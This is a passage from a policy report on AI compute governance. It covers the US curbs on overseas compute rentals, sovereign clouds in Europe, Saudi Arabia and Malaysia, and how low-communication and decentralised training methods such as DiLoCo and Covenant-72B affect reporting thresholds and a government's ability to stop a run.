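In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and existing rentals can continue until February, so most of the early evidence is what companies expect to happen. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. According to Hindustan Times, both companies and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu have less in reserve and need regular releases to attract investors.

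Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and was already late. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters source who said US restrictions on overseas computing could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Some of the delay may instead come from American companies blocking Chinese attempts to distil their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the blocking mainly affects post-training for intermediate releases, while the loss of rented compute affects the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

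ChinaTalk modelled the rule's longer-term effect as a delay in the growth of China's compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, or five to six months if it stops half. The delay in the capabilities of Chinese models would probably be shorter, since developers can learn from published work and distil stronger models.

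About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty over how much rental the rule will stop. The amount stopped depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it detects intermediaries. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The data-centre provision applies in both. Advanced chips shipped to Kazakhstan also need a licence because of their destination, but those shipped to Japan do not, so in Japan BIS would depend more on what local data centres tell their suppliers.

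## Sovereign clouds and the limits of jurisdiction

The American rule on rented computing power reaches a foreign data centre through the companies that sell it chips. Activity inside the data centre is mainly a matter for the country where it stands, and many governments want more control over that activity. A sovereign cloud is a cloud computing service whose ownership, operation or legal status puts it under one state's law and limits foreign access. Governments want sovereign clouds so that they can protect sensitive data and keep services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. These clouds also change who can see the records that compute oversight relies on.

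### Five meanings of "sovereign"

Companies and ministries use "sovereign" for very different arrangements. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. The table separates five arrangements by the records they affect.

| What the state secures | What outsiders lose | What local authorities gain |
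|---|---|---|
| Data kept in the country | Foreign regulators lose any copies of files and logs on their own territory | Courts and data-protection authorities can order access on site |
| Local operation | Staff at a foreign parent company, and the regulators who supervise them, lose routine sight of usage logs | Inspectors can question the people who run the service |
| Local ownership | The former foreign owner's government loses its hold over billing and customer records | Company registries and cloud regulators can trace owners and accounts |
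| Immunity from foreign orders | Foreign courts and prosecutors can no longer compel the provider to hand over data | Local courts decide on every foreign request |
| Domestic chips | Export-control offices lose the record of the sale and the declared user | The industry ministry can count chips at the factory |

Keeping data in the country offers the weakest protection against foreign access, because American and Chinese laws both let the government demand data from companies under its jurisdiction, wherever they store it. Under the US CLOUD Act, a US-owned provider with logs in Frankfurt may have to produce them for an American court. But such orders apply to particular cases, so they never gave US regulators a running count of chip-hours in Europe. If a cloud becomes immune to them, foreign authorities lose the power to demand its data in an investigation.

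### Europe's assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposal to grade cloud services by their independence from foreign control. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Public bodies would have to buy services at one of four levels:

- **Level 1:** The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customers' data there. It assesses its own compliance.
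- **Level 2:** The staff also work in the EU. An independent auditor checks that no foreign government or company can read customers' data or disrupt the service.
- **Level 3:** The staff are EU citizens and no foreign government or company controls the provider, though the Commission can make exceptions for approved countries.
- **Level 4:** There are no exceptions for foreign control, and no foreign government or company controls the software.

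About 70% of existing public-sector work would need only level 1, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026), and American providers can generally meet that level. Only 1% of public services would need level 4. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies, as Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) reports. American companies already sell "sovereign" versions of their European services, but the European Commission considers these still subject to foreign law. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) expect the Cloud and AI Development Act to preserve the status quo more than change it. Negotiators aim to adopt it in late 2027.

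The audits matter more for compute oversight than the levels do. The European Commission suggests that auditors ask for a register of assets, purchase invoices, records identifying each server and its location, and a list of the provider's shareholders up to the ultimate owners. The provider would then give the same evidence to a national authority. For services at levels 2 to 4, this would come close to a chip registry, which no government has yet built.

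However, the audits would cover only services that providers want to sell to public bodies. A private developer could rent a large cluster elsewhere in Europe without appearing in them. The criteria also exclude hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American accelerators. The evidence would go to the authorities that approve cloud services, not to the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A separate article would have the Commission monitor the EU's total computing capacity, partly in FLOP, but not who uses it.

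The proposal could also conflict with chip tracking. At the first three levels, customers' data must stay in the EU unless the public body decides otherwise, and the Commission's definition of that data can include telemetry, the automatic measurements of a service's use. Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use tracking software that reports on the condition of GPUs as well as their location. A report on how hard a ministry's GPUs are working might count as telemetry, and sending it to an American company could then breach the rules.

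### Humain and the Gulf

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, is sovereign in its ownership. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns it and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain's cloud already serves government and business customers with Nvidia B300 chips, and the company also uses AMD and Qualcomm chips, as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports. All three suppliers are American, so Humain's growth depends on the US government.

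The US government has allowed Humain to buy 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. If each counts as 2.3 H100s, as a B200 does, they equal about 80,000 H100s, enough for two simultaneous 90-day runs at the American threshold. The Commerce Department announced the approval in November 2025, along with a similar one for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the details. American officials may therefore know a good deal about these chips, but other governments cannot tell what the reports cover.

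In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia agreed on about 27,000 more GPUs. The first 6,000 will serve customers of Humain's cloud, including government bodies. Another 21,000 should follow from mid-2027, most of them for an unnamed American customer, though that part still needs final agreements. If the American customer trains a large model there, it must still comply with the state laws that use a 10^26 threshold. No comparable outside duty applies to a model that the Saudi government trains for itself. The conditions on the American chips may be the only source of information about that work for anyone abroad.

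The Emirati plans are larger. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. One gigawatt supports about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's 2025 figures.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

In Malaysia, foreign companies supply much of the investment, and the government is trying to obtain records it has never had. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running.

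The minister later limited the plan to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Some Chinese accelerators might therefore be exempt, depending on how the law defines those controls. The ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, but said it would collect customer information under the new requirements. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

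Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export or tranship advanced American AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The permits cover only chips whose owners apply. The proposed declarations would also count the chips that arrive, and inspectors could compare that count with the permits and the machines on site.

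Electricity use would provide a further but rough check, because power per GPU varies between systems. Humain's B300 systems need 14 megawatts for about 6,000 GPUs, or 2.3 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the equipment, and its next-generation systems need 3.3 kilowatts per GPU. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold about 43,000 B300s or 30,000 of the next-generation GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that GPUs do not always draw their rated power and may sit unused for some time after import. Power data can still expose a large mismatch. If a company had declared 50,000 B300s but its site never drew more than 20 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to visit. The minister has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites.

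Many operators also know little about who uses the chips. In colocation, a landlord provides space, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a building owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. YTL denies that its data centres helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers. In such an arrangement, the landlord can report the power and the tenant can report the GPUs, but the tenant will name the user only if the law requires it.

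### What encryption hides from the operator

A customer can keep data from a cloud provider without owning any machines, for example by encrypting the files and holding the keys. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty strategic importance of digital infrastructure* describes key management as a way for the data's owner to keep legal and operational control. If a foreign court orders the provider to hand over the files, the provider can supply only unreadable copies. But ordinary processors have to decrypt data before working on it, and someone who controls the server could then read it from memory.

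Confidential computing closes most of that gap. It works in four steps:

1. The processor creates a protected area whose contents other software on the machine, including the provider's, cannot read.
2. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and the measurement, which show that the chip is genuine and is running the expected software.
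4. The customer releases the decryption key to the protected area, where the work takes place.

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs support confidential computing, which hides the training data, code and model weights from the operator. Nvidia's standard confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which would otherwise help to show what kind of work the chip is doing.

The operator can still calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute from its billing records, and it can still measure power use and network traffic. A developer could also use the signed measurement in the second step to prove to a regulator which software ran, without revealing the weights. That would require the developer's cooperation and a prior agreement on which software to accept.

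### Defence work and states that regulate themselves

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company develops them. It does apply if a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, or if a police force later adopts a military system for ordinary law enforcement. The duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, so a defence ministry that trains a model and keeps it for its own secret use would normally not have to notify the AI Office, even if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

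Such a project could be hard to notice from outside. A 90-day training run at the European threshold needs about 1,400 chips as fast as a B200. If each chip used as much power as those in Humain's B300 systems, together they would draw a little over three megawatts, which would not stand out at a large military base.

By contrast, the European Commission's proposed cloud law includes defence and national security among the areas where governments must assess which assurance level they need. Levels 3 and 4 would allow classified EU information to be hosted securely. An auditor could therefore inspect the servers and ownership of a cloud that hosts defence work, but the AI Office would have no right to know how much training took place on it.

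States have real reasons for this secrecy. Publishing a defence ministry's training compute would show an adversary something about its capabilities. But a parliamentary committee or an audit office with security clearance could receive the figures confidentially.

Independent checks become harder when a state owns the cloud, is its main customer and regulates it. In a commercial market, a provider's bill, a customer's accounts and a developer's report come from parties with different interests, so a false figure in one may conflict with another. At Humain, the state owns the provider, supplies some of the customers and writes the law. Its records may be accurate, but if they were wrong, few people inside the system would have both the evidence and a reason to object.

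Europe has a milder version of the problem. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened a call for AI gigafactories, very large publicly supported data centres, and it hopes to mobilise €20 billion for them, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Under the cloud proposal, the Commission would also select advanced AI projects for support, and the EU would at least match the computing time that member states give them, as far as capacity allows. The Commission's AI Office would supervise any resulting general-purpose models. Other EU institutions, national governments and courts can challenge the Commission, so the conflict of interest is smaller than in a state with no independent oversight. The Commission could also require a full compute report from any project that trains models on publicly funded computing time.

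### American chips in other countries' clouds

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and Aalto University, examines countries' control over AI computing by looking at the computing capacity on their territory and the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and supply the accelerators. The study covered nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. These providers had 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres), of which 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training. Most countries therefore have no large public AI cloud to inspect.

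The census counts regions rather than chips, so a small site counts as much as a huge one. It also leaves out private clusters and smaller providers, so it misses many of the newest state-backed projects. It is better evidence of how few countries host the major clouds than of how much compute each country controls.

The same three tests are useful for the regional cases. Humain's cloud is in Saudi Arabia and Saudi-owned, but its chips are American. A European service at level 4 would be in the same position, because Europe depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced chips. Malaysia hosts a great deal of computing capacity but has much less control over the companies that own and use it. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, which surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, finds that these products can increase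 domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

When a sovereign cloud depends on American hardware, the American government can record the sale, attach conditions to it and withhold the next shipment. The cloud's operator can still keep usage records from American officials.

### Better local oversight, less shared information

Sovereign clouds can strengthen oversight within a country. Local inspectors can enter a building, question its staff and fine its owner, which foreign regulators usually cannot do. Malaysia's trade ministry would gain information that operators never had to provide, and European authorities would gain server inventories that now exist only in company files. Foreign governments often had little regular information to lose, as the wide range of estimates for Chinese rentals shows, so the main loss is in what governments can learn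 together.

That loss matters when someone has to add up a developer's total compute. Suppose a company uses 1,500 H100s for 90 days in each of three countries to develop one model. At 40% utilisation, each country's records would show at most about 4.6×10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. The total would be about 1.4×10^25. Each authority could have accurate records and still not know that the company had passed the threshold, unless the company reported it or the authorities compared figures.

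Malaysia has offered to share limited information. Johari said American authorities could ask his government to confirm facts about particular GPUs, which would not give them the full register. How freely a government answers will depend partly on its interests. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). That gives officials a reason not to look too closely at large customers. But the data centres also need American chips, and after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia moved to advise operators not to host those companies. A government with its own supply of accelerators would have less reason to cooperate.

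## Training spread over many sites

A company that trains one model in three countries, as in the example above, has to keep three distant groups of chips working on the same parameters. Until recently this was hardly practical, because the groups had to exchange too much data too often. Much of compute oversight relies on that limit, because it meant that a large training run needed a large cluster, and large clusters are easy to find. Engineers have since cut the data sent between sites by a factor of several hundred, so the limit no longer applies to every run.

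### Why training needed one large cluster

The usual way to train a model on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. One training step goes as follows:

1. Each group runs its data through its copy and works out a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the change needed to reduce the error.
2. The groups send one another their gradients and take the average.
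3. Every group applies that average to its copy, so all the copies stay identical.

The groups then start again. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about 235,000 such steps.

A model with 70 billion parameters has a gradient of 70 billion numbers, which at 16 bits each make 140 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each group has to send that much every ten seconds:

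140 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 s = 112 gigabits per second

The group also has to receive the average before it can begin the next step, so a real link would have to be faster still. Data centres have such links between their machines. A household connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, nearly 2,000 times less. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in this way over household connections would take 5,000 years.

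If the groups exchanged data only once every 500 steps, they would have 5,000 seconds to send the same 140 gigabytes. The average rate would fall to 0.224 gigabits per second, which a good office connection can carry.

Chips within a group still need fast links. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so it is split across the chips in a group. These chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each group is therefore still a small cluster, and only the traffic between groups shrinks.

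### DiLoCo, step by step

Low-communication training is the name for methods in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely, so that slow links suffice. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One round has five steps:

1. All k groups start from the same parameters, θ.
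2. Each group takes H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others. H is typically 500. The copies drift apart, and group i ends with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, θ − θᵢ, sums up what it learned in those 500 steps.
4. The groups average their differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. An outer update moves the shared parameters by an amount based on Δ, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

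The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the copies, but this performed poorly in the tests. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from previous rounds, so repeated changes in the same direction build up.

With eight groups training a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 while communicating 500 times less than conventional training, which reached 15.30 with the same data and compute. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, and using more than eight groups brought little further improvement.

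DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not peak traffic, because the groups send everything at once at the end of each round and wait for the transfer to finish. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the groups would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait another 5,000 seconds for a link of 0.224 gigabits per second to carry the results, leaving the chips idle half the time.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to deal with this. They divided the model into fragments and exchanged one at a time on a staggered schedule to spread out the traffic. The groups kept training while a fragment was in transit and blended in the result when it arrived. They also sent each number using only four bits. With these changes, the groups training the 70-billion-parameter model could exchange every fragment once per 100 steps at a steady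 0.28 gigabits per second, with almost no idle time.

In a test on a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, conventional training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between groups of chips, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 and reached the same error. On a link of one gigabit per second, the conventional run would have taken about 1,100 hours and the streaming run under nine. Larger models do not necessarily need faster links, because computing time grows faster than the amount of data to send. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips busy 95% of the time with links of one to five gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 300 gigabits per second to do the same.

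Both versions still make the groups move in step, so one slow or broken group delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by letting each group, called a learner, train at its own speed. Each learner keeps reporting its step and token counts to a central program. The program collects a fragment of the model from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A learner that fails drops out and catches up later.

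The main purpose of the training method in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) was reliability. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, one fails about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a system, eight decoupled learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could shrink to avoid failed chips. The two methods produced almost identical test scores for a five-billion-parameter model. The paper also reports that Google DeepMind used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can largely supply.

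Every learner in this design reports its token count, so the central program holds a running total for the whole run. This total is useful for oversight because multiplying it by six times the number of parameters gives the training compute.

### One company with several data centres

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many owners contribute hardware and no central body is in charge. Both use the same algorithms but pose very different problems for a regulator.

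Distributed training is already common among the largest developers. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and OpenAI used more than one data centre for GPT-4.5. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. Developers usually spread training out to get enough electricity. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and few places could supply several gigawatts.

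Epoch AI worked out what a ten-gigawatt run would require if a company spread it over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The run would use ordinary data parallelism, synchronising the sites at every step. It could process about 1.1 billion tokens per step, so each step would last nearly five seconds, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to synchronise. Light crosses the 4,800 km of cable in 24 milliseconds, so the sites could synchronise in time if each link carried six million gigabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

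Such a company would be easy to see. The smallest of its 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 1,530 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. That site could complete seven simultaneous training runs at the American threshold in 90 days. Splitting a giant run among sites of this size gives a regulator more conspicuous buildings to count.

Low-communication training makes it harder for outsiders to tell which sites are working together. It can use existing connections, so there may be no permits or construction records linking the sites, as there would be for a dedicated fibre network. Satellite images would still show each site's capacity, but only the company could say how much of it went into one model.

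### Public runs by many owners

Several start-ups have trained models over the internet on hardware owned by different people. The table lists the main runs. The compute figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B come from the formula 6 × P × D.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (late 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Approved contributors, up to 112 H100s |
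| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | At least 70, open to anyone, up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 machines, open to anyone |

The start-up Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, a training run that used DiLoCo to connect machines on different continents. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes exchanging updates. The finished model scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored no better than guessing after its first run.

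Covenant-72B was a large improvement. The company Covenant AI ran the training with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s. The participants trained alone for 20 minutes and then sent only the most significant changes, at two bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Each participant stored the changes it left out and added them to a later update. An exchange took 70 seconds over ordinary internet links, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

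The model scored 67.1% on MMLU. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better on some other tests. The result shows that training over the internet can match training on an ordinary cluster of similar scale, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, it is little evidence about the current frontier.

A training run open to outside contributors may receive faulty or copied work, a problem that a single company does not have. Covenant AI used a validator, a program that tests whether an update reduces the model's error before accepting it. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. The count of training compute depends on whether it includes the rejected work. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 4.8×10^23 operations if the 1.1 trillion tokens include only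 accepted work. A count based on chips and hours would include the rejected work too, and would be about 44% higher if all participants had similar hardware. That is more than the 30% margin of error the European Commission allows.

Pluralis-8B is smaller but spread control further. Most participants used consumer graphics cards, which have too little memory for a full copy of the model. The organisers therefore gave each participant only one stage, a few consecutive layers, and passed the results from one stage to the next over the internet. According to *Agora* (2026), which describes the 40-day run, no participant ever held the full set of weights.

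Covenant-72B may not be the largest such model. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile, over links of one gigabit per second. It has begun retraining the model in public and has promised to release the weights, checkpoints and test results. Until it does, outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account to compare the model with Covenant-72B.

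Developers can also spread out some of the work that follows the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Generating attempts needs little contact between machines. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to turn QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, into INTELLECT-2. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

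### The cost in efficiency and the gap to the frontier

Training over slow links wastes some compute. Part of the waste is idle time, which the newer methods have nearly eliminated. Another part arises because the copies of the model drift apart, and their average is a little worse than a single model trained on all the data.

Epoch AI estimates the second loss from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a centralised one. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with nearly that many groups, and the loss may be smaller for large models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no difference in test scores between eight learners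 and conventional training for models of up to nine billion parameters. For layers split among consumer cards, *Agora* reports a measured efficiency of 63% of that of a central H100 cluster, so the same training takes about 1.6 times as much computing capacity.

A penalty of this size would not stop a determined group that had enough chips, but getting the chips is a larger obstacle. At its peak, the training of Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 370 H100s, if each participant supplied the minimum. Reaching the American threshold in 90 days would take 32,500 H100s.

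In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4, the largest run then known. Covenant-72B's final compute was also about a thousandth of Grok 4's. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown by a factor of 20 a year since 2020, and that used in frontier runs by a factor of five. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that the projects can find enough hardware this decade.

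More recent growth has been slower. The largest run grew eightfold in the roughly 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, the gap to the frontier would stay the same.

Decentralised training is much closer to the fixed regulatory thresholds than to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute that would meet the European threshold for systemic risk, and a two-hundredth of the American one. If compute grows fivefold a year, a decentralised run would pass the European threshold early in 2028 and the American one in 2029. At the older rate of twentyfold a year, it would pass the European threshold in spring 2027 and the American one around the end of that year. Two or three runs are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that legislators have less time than the comparison with Grok 4 implies.

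Past volunteer projects give some idea of how much hardware people might pool. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, reached 2.4×10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days would give about 2×10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is very different from AI training, so the figure is only an order-of-magnitude guide. The Bitcoin network gives a higher bound. Its machines cannot train AI models, but they cost about $30 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that this sum would buy an AI data centre capable of a training run of 3×10^27 operations. Bitcoin miners earn money, though, and contributors to an AI model would need a comparable reason to spend that much.

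### Cluster-size reports

Ansari notes that President Biden's executive order required reports on computing clusters only if their network was faster than 100 gigabits per second. In the 70-billion-parameter example, conventional training needs 112 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needs less than one. Under a definition like this, sites that exchange data only occasionally count as separate clusters, even when they work closely together on the same model.

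Distributing training over many sites makes little difference to what a large company would have to report. Each of the 23 sites in the ten-gigawatt plan would by itself exceed the computing speed at which the order required a report. Decentralised training, however, would go unreported. A participant in Covenant-72B with eight B200s had the equivalent of 18 H100s, and even the whole network was far below the reporting threshold.

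A developer can divide a run among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Financial regulators face the same problem when customers split a large deposit into small ones. Low-communication training makes compute structuring more practical, and Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several providers. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models the problem and finds that developers could carry out runs above existing thresholds on hardware below the sizes proposed for registration, though at a higher cost.

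The thresholds do not depend on where a developer does the training. The European Commission counts all the operations that go into a model, so a developer who divides a run among ten sites has the same duty to report it. But dividing the run makes a missing report harder for anyone else to notice. Providers could notice more if they compared records, and Kryś and colleagues recommend combining know-your-customer checks, workload monitoring and functions built into the chips. They consider progress on all of these too slow. The American rule on rented computing power already counts linked data centres together, but only for customers tied to certain countries.

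### Stopping a run

A government that wants to stop a distributed run can order the company in charge to end it, but closing a single site would be less effective than it used to be. In conventional training, losing one site halts the run until engineers reorganise it. With Decoupled DiLoCo, losing one site in eight removes about an eighth of the capacity, and the others carry on. Google designed the system to cope with broken hardware, but closing a site by court order has the same effect on the run. If the sites are in different countries, a single government may be unable to close enough of them, so its influence depends on whether it has jurisdiction over the company.

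Decentralised training can leave nobody to receive an order to stop. In its fullest form, the participants' machines find one another, check each other's work and admit newcomers without anyone's approval, and they reorganise when a machine leaves. Some people in the field call this the "no off-switch" problem, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to it. They point out that it goes beyond the difficulty of recalling an open-weight model. Anyone can copy published weights, but running a large model for many users still takes specialised hardware, which is mostly in data centres that a government can find. If volunteers' machines could also run the model jointly, governments would have less control over its use as well.

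As of July 2025, no project had reached full decentralisation, and Covenant-72B still fell short in 2026. Its participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the validator decided which updates counted. Pressure on Cloudflare or the validator could have interrupted the run. Pluralis-8B has a different weak point, because the rest of the model would be useless if everyone who held a particular stage left and no copy of that stage survived.

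### Who is responsible

When one company trains a model at several sites, it is the developer under every law that uses a compute threshold, and it has the figures it needs to report. How it divides the work among its data centres is an internal matter.

When the chips have many owners, several parties could count as the developer: the people who wrote the training software, the company that organised the run, whoever operated the validator, or the contributors. A contributor with eight chips did a small part of the computation and may have had no say in the data or the design. Making each contributor liable for the whole model would be harsh and hard to enforce across dozens of countries. It makes more sense to hold responsible whoever sets the rules of the run or publishes the result.

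Covenant AI organised the training of Covenant-72B and published the weights under an open licence. Training used 4.8×10^23 operations, which is above the level at which the European Union normally treats a language model as general-purpose. If the model is on the European market, Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for the provider's duties. It is harder to decide who has those duties for a system like Pluralis-8B, in which no one holds all the weights, and it would be hardest for a network without any organiser.

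These projects have so far been unusually open. Covenant AI published its model's size, data, participation and intermediate versions, and a public blockchain recorded participants' identifiers. Outsiders can estimate the model's training compute more accurately than that of most commercial models. The participants want recruits and recognition, so they have good reason to publicise their work. A group with something to hide would not do this, but it would also have to find hardware without advertising for it.

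### Whether computing can be governed at all

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that AI can be regulated as something distinct. Mueller sees it as distributed computing that relies on chips, networks, data and software found throughout the economy, so seriously trying to control it would mean controlling computing in general. Models trained by strangers over home and office connections seem to support this view. A regulator trying to detect every run on the scale of Pluralis-8B would have to watch several hundred ordinary machines, and such monitoring would intrude on many people who had nothing to do with AI.

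Compute thresholds, however, are meant only to find the few largest runs, and developers who have a choice still concentrate their chips at large sites. Crusoe, a data-centre company, is building a site in Wyoming that starts at 1.8 gigawatts and could grow to ten. Microsoft plans to link several very large data centres, one of which, in Wisconsin, will draw multiple gigawatts. A single site has fewer connections that can fail and is simpler to run. It also lets a developer adopt new training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can power and to link them only when they need more.

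Better algorithms for slow links are unlikely to reverse this, because large companies can use them too, and Google invented most of them. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers arrange their compute without reducing how much they need, so export controls on chips remain effective. They suggest that these controls should also address memory and the networking inside servers, which every group of chips needs even if it rarely communicates with other groups.

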